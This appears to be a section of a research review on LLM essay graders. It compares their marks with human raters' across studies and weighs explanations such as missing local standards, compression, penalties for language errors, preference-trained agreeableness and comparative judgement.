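The eight cases include severe, lenient and mixed results, and neither the type of task nor the type of human reference sorts them neatly.

| Task | Graders | Direction of the offset | Compression | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science teachers' comments on lesson videos | GPT-4; trained classifier | GPT-4 lenient; classifier strict | Not reported | Three raters |
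| Short explanations of evolution | Several LLMs; trained scorer | LLMs generous on some ideas but too ready to find misconceptions; trained scorer slightly strict | Not reported | Expert-checked scores |
| School essays on iPads and censorship | GPT-3.5; four trained scorers | GPT-3.5 unknown; trained scorers near zero | Present in the trained scorers | Research assistants or trained raters |
| American school essays | LLMs without training | Severe | Harsher on better essays, partly because of chance errors | Two raters per essay |
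| Brazilian and American essays | Twelve LLMs | Severe, with one exception | Real on two of four American tasks | One practice-site mark (Brazil); two trained raters (US) |
| Bioscience essays | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 | Mostly lenient | Very strong | One lecturer per essay |
| Psychology assignments | Claude, Gemini, GPT | Slightly severe | Strong, partly because of chance errors | One moderated mark |
| Estonian examination essays | Five LLMs in grade 9, two in grade 12 | Mixed in grade 9; lenient in grade 12 | Not reported | Average of two raters |

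Researchers have offered several explanations for these offsets. Each predicts a different pattern, so the cases can help to tell them apart.

### No local standard

An LLM that sees only instructions and a rubric has little information about the typical quality of answers that local raters give a 4. If this is the main cause of the offsets, they could go in either direction, and they should differ widely between models marking the same work, change with the wording of the prompt, and shrink after training on local marks.

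The differences between models are large. Sunkavalli attributed 16.7% of the variance in marks on the Brazilian essays to differences between models, a larger share than for any other source except the essays themselves. In Estonia, the highest and lowest of five models' average marks for the same grade 9 essays were a fifth of the scale apart. By contrast, the trained engine's average in Texas was within about 0.2 points out of ten of the human average in every grade.

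*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), a study of two computer-science exams, also supports the other two predictions. Adding a short instruction to be a strict grader pushed the marks of 14 out of 17 open-weight models far from the human marks, and three models stopped grading altogether. These failures came from two sentences about withholding credit, not from the stern tone. Five small models fine-tuned on about 3,900 human-graded answers agreed with the human graders at least as well as another human did, and harsh instructions changed their average error by at most 0.32 marks. The figures give the size of the errors but not their direction, though an instruction to withhold credit presumably lowered the marks.

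A prompt that asked for a strict grader may also have lowered the LLM's marks in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), where an LLM and a certified human graded essay answers that 23 models had written for a financial analysts' exam. The LLM gave 5.6 points less than the human on average. The reference answer it received was also generally shorter than the answers it marked. In Estonia, though, asking GPT-4.1 to be stricter barely changed its marks.

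The lack of a local standard can't explain why so many essay graders err in the same direction. If each of the eleven models that marked the American essays had been equally likely to be lenient or severe, all eleven would have erred in the same direction about one time in 1,024. This figure overstates the evidence, because the models come from only four providers and probably learned from similar text. But all thirty offsets that Kucia and colleagues measured were negative too, so something seems to push marks down on this kind of essay.

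### Scored examples in the prompt

Scored examples should give a model some of the standard it lacks, but few studies report how examples change the offset. Kay and colleagues report that adding human marks cut ChatGPT's offset from about +7 to between +2 and +4 when it marked bioscience essays in one long chat. In the science teachers' study, GPT-4 was given three examples and still had a very large positive offset on one question. On American essays, GPT-4o scored 0.9 points below the raters without examples and came much closer to them in a different test with examples, but the essays and the rest of the prompt also changed.

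The study of Chinese learners' writing by Jiao and colleagues provides another clue, because all ten of its LLMs received scored examples. One of the two human raters prepared the examples from samples by the College Board, which runs the exam, and pieces this rater had already scored. The next table gives average overall marks across the four tasks, on a scale from 0 to 6. The rater who prepared the examples averaged 3.49 and the other rater 3.93.

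| Model | Average mark | Offset from the rater who prepared the examples | Offset from the other rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 3.62 | +0.13 | −0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.57 | +0.08 | −0.36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.49 | 0.00 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.45 | −0.04 | −0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.43 | −0.06 | −0.50 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 3.34 | −0.15 | −0.59 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 3.28 | −0.21 | −0.64 |
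| Gemini 1.5 | 3.19 | −0.30 | −0.74 |
| OpenAI o1 | 3.01 | −0.48 | −0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 2.52 | −0.97 | −1.41 |

On overall marks, six of the ten models came within 0.15 points of the rater who prepared the examples, while all ten scored well below the other rater. The models may have picked up the first rater's standard from the examples. However, this rater was more lenient when scoring separate traits, and on those scores all ten models were stricter than both humans. The study also did not test the models without examples, so the close match on overall marks could be a coincidence.

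The wider literature doesn't settle the question. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. The QWK between LLMs and humans ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 across the studies, and from 0.03 to 0.59 within one study that varied the model, prompt and essays. Li and colleagues report that agreement tended to be higher when the prompt contained a detailed rubric and example essays, but they gave up recording whether studies had used prompt engineering or fine-tuning because the papers were often unclear about it.

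The reported results also measure agreement, but not whether the model scored essays too high or too low. Examples could raise QWK by making a harsh model more lenient, making a lenient model harsher, or improving how the model ranks the essays.

### Reasoning before the score

Some models reason at length before they answer. This should lower the marks if it helps the model find more faults, and raise them if it helps the model interpret clumsy sentences.

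The Chinese data contain two pairs of models that roughly test this. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, gave scores that averaged 0.27 points lower than GPT-4o's, and its severity was 0.4 logits higher. DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, gave scores that averaged 0.06 points higher than DeepSeek V3's, a difference small enough to be chance. The models in each pair differ in more than their use of reasoning, so even the difference between o1 and GPT-4o may have another cause.

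A model can give reasons similar to a human rater's and still give a different mark. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) compared the explanations for one of the email tasks in the same data. They represented each explanation's meaning as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. When o1 and the rater gave the same mark, o1's explanations were closer to the rater's than any other model's were. Yet o1's average mark on this task was 3.10, while the rater's was 3.73. The explanations were also no less similar when the two marks were a point apart.

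Asking for the comment before the score is a simpler way to make a model reason first. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) tried both orders on 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in their second language. GPT-4o's two sets of scores agreed at a QWK of 0.75, about the same level of agreement as when the researchers only raised its temperature. Llama 3's agreed at 0.51, so the order mattered more for that model. The paper doesn't report which order produced higher scores.

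One result from outside education clearly shows the direction of an effect. In Guo's test on conference papers, critiques by a newer Claude model led to acceptance much less often than critiques by an older one, even when the same models turned both sets of critiques into ratings. What a model writes before scoring can therefore make its scores harsher or more lenient, depending on the model.

### Compression and the level of the class

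Compression makes the offset depend on the level of the class. If the machine's marks follow a straight line, and the crossing mark is the point at which they equal the human marks, then

offset = (1 − slope) × (crossing mark − class average)

For the British psychology assignments, this gives (1 − 0.27) × (60 − 63.5), or −2.6, close to the observed offset.

Something similar happens when a grader can only accept or reject an answer, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows. The share of answers that the grader accepts is too high by the number of bad answers it accepts, and too low by the number of good answers it rejects:

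offset = share of bad answers × chance of accepting one − share of good answers × chance of rejecting one

A grader with fixed error rates can give too much credit to one class and too little to another. If it accepted 30% of bad answers and rejected 10% of good ones, it would give too much credit overall in a class where fewer than 75% of the answers are good, and too little where more than 75% are.

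The Estonian results fit this explanation fairly well. The human average was lower in grade 12 than in grade 9, and the two models that marked both grades had higher offsets in grade 12.

But compression doesn't fully explain the bioscience study's results. Moving from separate chats to one long chat raised GPT-4o's offset by about six marks on the same fifty essays. Given the study's overall slope, that moves the crossing mark from about 67 to 73. The class's position can't explain this rise, because the class hadn't changed.

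In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) had five LLMs mark 67 proposals for improving mental well-being. A class of master's students in Milan wrote the proposals in Italian, each about 2,500 to 3,000 words long. Four of the five models were more lenient than the human raters, whose average mark was already over 26 out of 30. This result is even harder to reconcile with the idea that models pull marks towards the middle of the scale, since all five should then have been more severe than the humans.

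| Grader | Average, out of 30 | Offset | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 26.3 | | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 29.1 | +2.8 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 29.0 | +2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | 27.7 | +1.4 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek v2 | 26.8 | +0.5 | 0.6 |
| Mistral 24B | 25.6 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

The models' marks had much less spread than the raters', but they bunched near the top. Averaging three attempts per essay narrowed the models' spread slightly. Compression can therefore pull marks towards whatever mark a model usually gives for that task, which may be far from the middle, but it doesn't explain where that usual mark comes from. One possible source is the rubric, which reserved 9 or 10 points for work that was "highly coherent and logically structured". A model may judge that much postgraduate writing fits that description.

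Gaggioli and colleagues also found correlations of about zero between the models' total marks and the raters'. These correlations are weaker evidence about the models than they seem, because nearly all the human marks were high. The researchers also couldn't estimate how reliable the human marks were, because nobody recorded which rater had marked which essay.

*Comparing English Essay Scoring*, a study of 1,244 essays by learners of English, also reports the clearest differences between LLM and human scores at the ends of the scale. Compression would produce this pattern, but so would chance errors in the human marks.

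### Credit for implied meaning

If LLMs credit ideas that a student only implies, they should be lenient when the rubric lists ideas to find, especially on weak answers. Crediting implied ideas should not make them lenient about spelling.

The science teachers' study fits well, because almost every answer to its second question mentioned something the teacher did. GPT-4o's results on evolution fit in part, because it credited limited resources and misconceptions far more often than the experts did, but it missed heritability more often than it wrongly credited it. The Israeli biology answers also fit, since GPT-5.2 found ideas in the weakest answers that the expert did not find.

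Reading too much into answers does not easily explain the grades on the Spanish computing answers, because Qwen was lenient and DeepSeek severe. Both models might do it, but then something stronger must have lowered DeepSeek's grades. On the astronomy homework, both LLMs were stricter than the human grader, and most of the extra errors they reported were real.

Essay graders that are severe overall don't refute the explanation, because few essay rubrics require particular ideas. But for essays, the explanation could at most account for why some models are less harsh on content than on language.

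### Language errors and polish

A grader that penalizes language errors heavily should be harsher on language than on content in the same essays. It should also be harsher on school students and language learners than on fluent adults.

Results on American school essays and essays by learners of English strongly support the first prediction. With a short prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama marked grammar a full point too low on a five-point scale and cohesion only 0.12 too low. Part of that contrast depends on the prompt, however. When Kucia and colleagues supplied the full rubric, grammar scores were still close to one point too low, but cohesion scores were now 0.55 too low, so the gap between the two traits shrank by more than half. The researchers did not investigate whether the harshness originates in the text the models learned from or in later training.

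The Chinese-language data show a similar but smaller difference. The table compares the LLMs' marks with the average of the two human raters' marks. All the writers were learners.

| | Task completion | Delivery | Language use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten LLMs | −0.38 | −0.40 | −0.57 |
| ChatGPT 4o | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.76 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.22 | −0.13 | −0.10 |

ChatGPT 4o was over half a point harsher on language than on whether the student had completed the task. ChatGPT 3.5 showed no such difference, so even models from the same company don't all grade language more harshly.

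The same preference could make a model lenient towards polished work. *AI as Essay Grader* (2025), the Technical University of Munich's summary of research by Seßler and colleagues, describes a comparison in which 37 teachers and five LLMs marked 20 German school essays on ten criteria. GPT-4 tended to reward polished language and neat formatting, while the teachers cared more about the logic of the plot and the quality of the main part. The models' marks for spelling, punctuation and expression often matched the teachers', but the models were more generous overall.

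In Milan, the models were also most lenient on coherence, where all five marked higher than the raters, by 0.2 to 1.6 points out of ten. On originality, their marks ranged from 0.3 points below the raters' to 0.5 above, out of eight. Gaggioli and colleagues suggest that models can partly infer coherence from markers of structure, so the models may have given higher marks to text that looked well organised.

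So this explanation could account for why models were severe towards American school students and lenient towards postgraduates in Milan, but it fits other cases poorly. The British psychology students presumably wrote fairly fluently, yet all three models marked them slightly low. The German writers were still at school, but the models were generous to them. In the bioscience study, ChatGPT marked presentation more severely than anything else, although it may not have seen the colours and images that this criterion covered. The models in the Estonian study were more generous in grade 12, where the prompt didn't ask them to be lenient about language errors.

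If LLMs do give lower marks because of language errors, published research probably makes them look harsher than they would be in other subjects. In 55 of the 65 studies that Li and colleagues collected, students wrote for a language class or a similar test. Students wrote about the content of another course in only seven. At least 31 of the studies involved people writing in a second language.

Preferences that LLMs show in other tasks don't always appear when they grade essays. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that LLMs comparing chatbot answers favour longer ones more than people do. On American school essays, human raters' marks rose more steeply with length than LLMs' marks did.

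### Models trained to be agreeable

After learning to predict text, most chatbots are trained further on human preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. If people prefer encouraging answers, this training might make a model less likely to say that work is wrong. If so, the model should accept bad work too often on most tasks, and it should have graded more strictly before this training.

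The best evidence that LLMs accept bad work comes from programming. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had LLMs write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had 14 LLMs judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. They compared these judgements with human ones for the feedback written by six of the models. Most of the LLM judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

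Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so this barely affected the averages. A judge with those rates would accept about 94% of the feedback when 92.5% was valid, an offset of 2 percentage points. If half the items were invalid, the same judge would accept about 86%, an offset of 36 points. The offset from agreeableness can therefore grow from almost nothing to very large as the quality of the work falls.

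But a fixed degree of agreeableness doesn't reproduce the science teachers' results. Human raters credited 58% of answers on student thinking and 39% on teacher response. The same judge would have credited about 87% and 83%, while rough estimates for GPT-4 are 70% and 95%. GPT-4 was less generous than that judge on the first question and more generous on the second, which suggests that something about the questions, rubrics or prompts affected its grading.

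Jain and colleagues call the imbalance between the two error rates "agreeableness". They did not test whether preference training caused it, and their design allows at least two other explanations. An LLM wrote every piece of invalid feedback, so each was a mistake that at least one LLM had already made, and other LLMs may have had the same blind spot. All 14 judges missed about a quarter of the invalid items, which either shared blind spots or shared agreeableness would produce. The prompt also attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant and included a worked example with valid feedback, either of which might have encouraged the judges to accept more.

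The judges also differed in how readily they accepted feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest rate of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest. It seems to have been stricter about accepting feedback in general, like a classifier with a higher cut-off.

Models don't have a general tendency to say yes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) rephrased classification questions so that "yes" sometimes meant agreeing with a statement and sometimes disagreeing. The models, including a Gemma 2 model, tended towards "no" in both cases. In the evolution study, however, Gemma 2 reported nearly every misconception far too often. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models were strongly inclined to answer "yes" and others "no".

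There is little evidence comparing models before and after preference training. The 2026 paper on logical inference describes an earlier test by Tjuatja and colleagues, who studied nine models and found that RLHF made models less sensitive to wording changes that bias people's survey answers. This result doesn't support the idea that preference training makes models more agreeable, but the survey questions had nothing to do with marking.

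*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports an attempt at a more direct comparison, between judges and their base models, the versions trained only to predict text. One base model answered every question with either 0 or 10. Another failed a basic validity check on all three tasks, even when the researchers calculated its scores from the probabilities of its possible answers. Because these base models couldn't apply a rubric, the comparison can't separate any new preference from the ability to judge. A better test would have a model that can already follow instructions mark the same essays just before and just after preference training.

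The models that grade essays severely are the strongest evidence against agreeableness as a general explanation. Most of them are chat models that have been through this kind of training, yet they usually give American school essays much lower marks than human raters do. If agreeableness raises their marks, something else must lower them by more.

LLMs could be both too generous to factually weak answers in good prose and too harsh on sound answers with many spelling mistakes if they miss errors of content but penalize errors of language. On the weakest computing answers, the models' comments mentioned misconceptions much less often than the instructor's did. Baumartz and colleagues cite a study in medical education in which ChatGPT failed to identify incorrect statements. Researchers could test this explanation by inserting factual errors and spelling mistakes separately into the same essays.

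### Peculiarities of the human marks

If the human raters are unusually generous, every machine looks more severe by the same amount. The choice of human raters can therefore change whether a machine looks generous or severe, but it can't create differences between machines that marked the same essays.

Sunkavalli confirmed this on the Brazilian data by comparing each model with the average of all the models instead of with the human marks. The order of the models and the spread between them stayed the same, so only their apparent severity depends on the practice websites' markers.

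When grading the Chinese writing, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude were slightly more lenient than one certified rater and more severe than the other. An offset of a third of a point on that scale is therefore within normal disagreement between human raters. The same caution applies to the psychology results, where Gemini's offset at Nottingham was less than one mark out of 100.

The explanation fits the American essays much less well. Their two trained raters differed by only about 1% of the scale on average, while the models marked the letters 24% too low. Even if both raters had learned the same generous standard, the models would still be using a very different one. The explanation also can't account for the Estonian grade 9 results, where one model was severe and another lenient compared with the same two raters.

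Human marks near one end of a scale also limit how large the offset can be in that direction. In Milan, the raters averaged 5.59 out of 6 for pertinence, and three of the five models gave every proposal a 6, so their offset of +0.41 was the largest possible. On the American letters, the raters averaged 4.26 out of 6, so a model could be at most 1.7 points lenient but up to 3.3 points severe. Having more room to be severe doesn't make a model mark low, though.

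### Choosing the better of two essays

In comparative judgement, the judge reads two essays and chooses the better one instead of giving each a mark. Software then combines many such choices into a single scale. Schools and exam boards developed the method for human judges, but an LLM can do the judging too.

A grader's general severity drops out of each choice. Suppose a judge's impression of an essay is its quality minus the judge's severity. The difference between two essays is then

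(quality of A − severity) − (quality of B − severity) = quality of A − quality of B

A very strict judge and a very generous one would choose the same essay from a pair. Compression also matters less, because moving two marks closer together doesn't change which is higher.

The judge's preferences remain, however. Suppose teachers give content 80% of the weight and language 20%, while a model weights them equally.

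| | Content | Language | Teachers' mark | Model's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Essay B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The teachers would choose A and the model B. Making more comparisons with the same model would only establish its own ranking more precisely.

Comparisons also produce a scale without a fixed level. The usual statistical models use only the differences between essays, so adding a point to every essay's score would fit the choices equally well. To award grades, examiners have to include work whose standard they already know. *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?*, from AQA, one of England's exam boards, suggests using scripts that show the standard at each grade boundary. These scripts serve the same purpose as anchor essays, and if examiners misjudge their standard, all the grades will be too high or too low.

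Researchers can also lose the correct level when they convert a ranking into marks. Baumartz and colleagues describe work by Shibata and Miyamura, who had five LLMs compare pairs of essays, trained a model on the choices, and scaled its results linearly to the rubric's range. This beat other prompting methods in most cases. But if the best essay in each class got the top mark and the worst got the bottom mark, a strong class and a weak one could get the same average. The offset would then depend on the class, even if the ranking were perfect.

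LLMs have their own biases when they compare answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research in which GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers about as often as people agreed with one another, but was sensitive to the order and length of the answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers reversed 14.7% of choices by MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger models tested, and 32% of choices by a small Qwen model. Showing each pair in both orders reduces this problem but doesn't correct a preference for longer answers, and the stronger models still showed some bias towards answers with harmless padding. These tests used answers to instructions, so the rates for school essays may differ.

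No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* argues that both humans and AI are better suited to comparing essays than to giving absolute marks. The company sells comparative judgement to schools, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It says on its website that its AI agrees with human decisions 82% to 83% of the time. How good that is depends on how close in quality the essays in each pair were and how often two humans would agree on them. The figure also doesn't show whether the disagreements follow a pattern. Counting how often the AI chose the essay with fewer language errors in those disagreements would show whether it favors such essays, as many LLMs do when they give marks.
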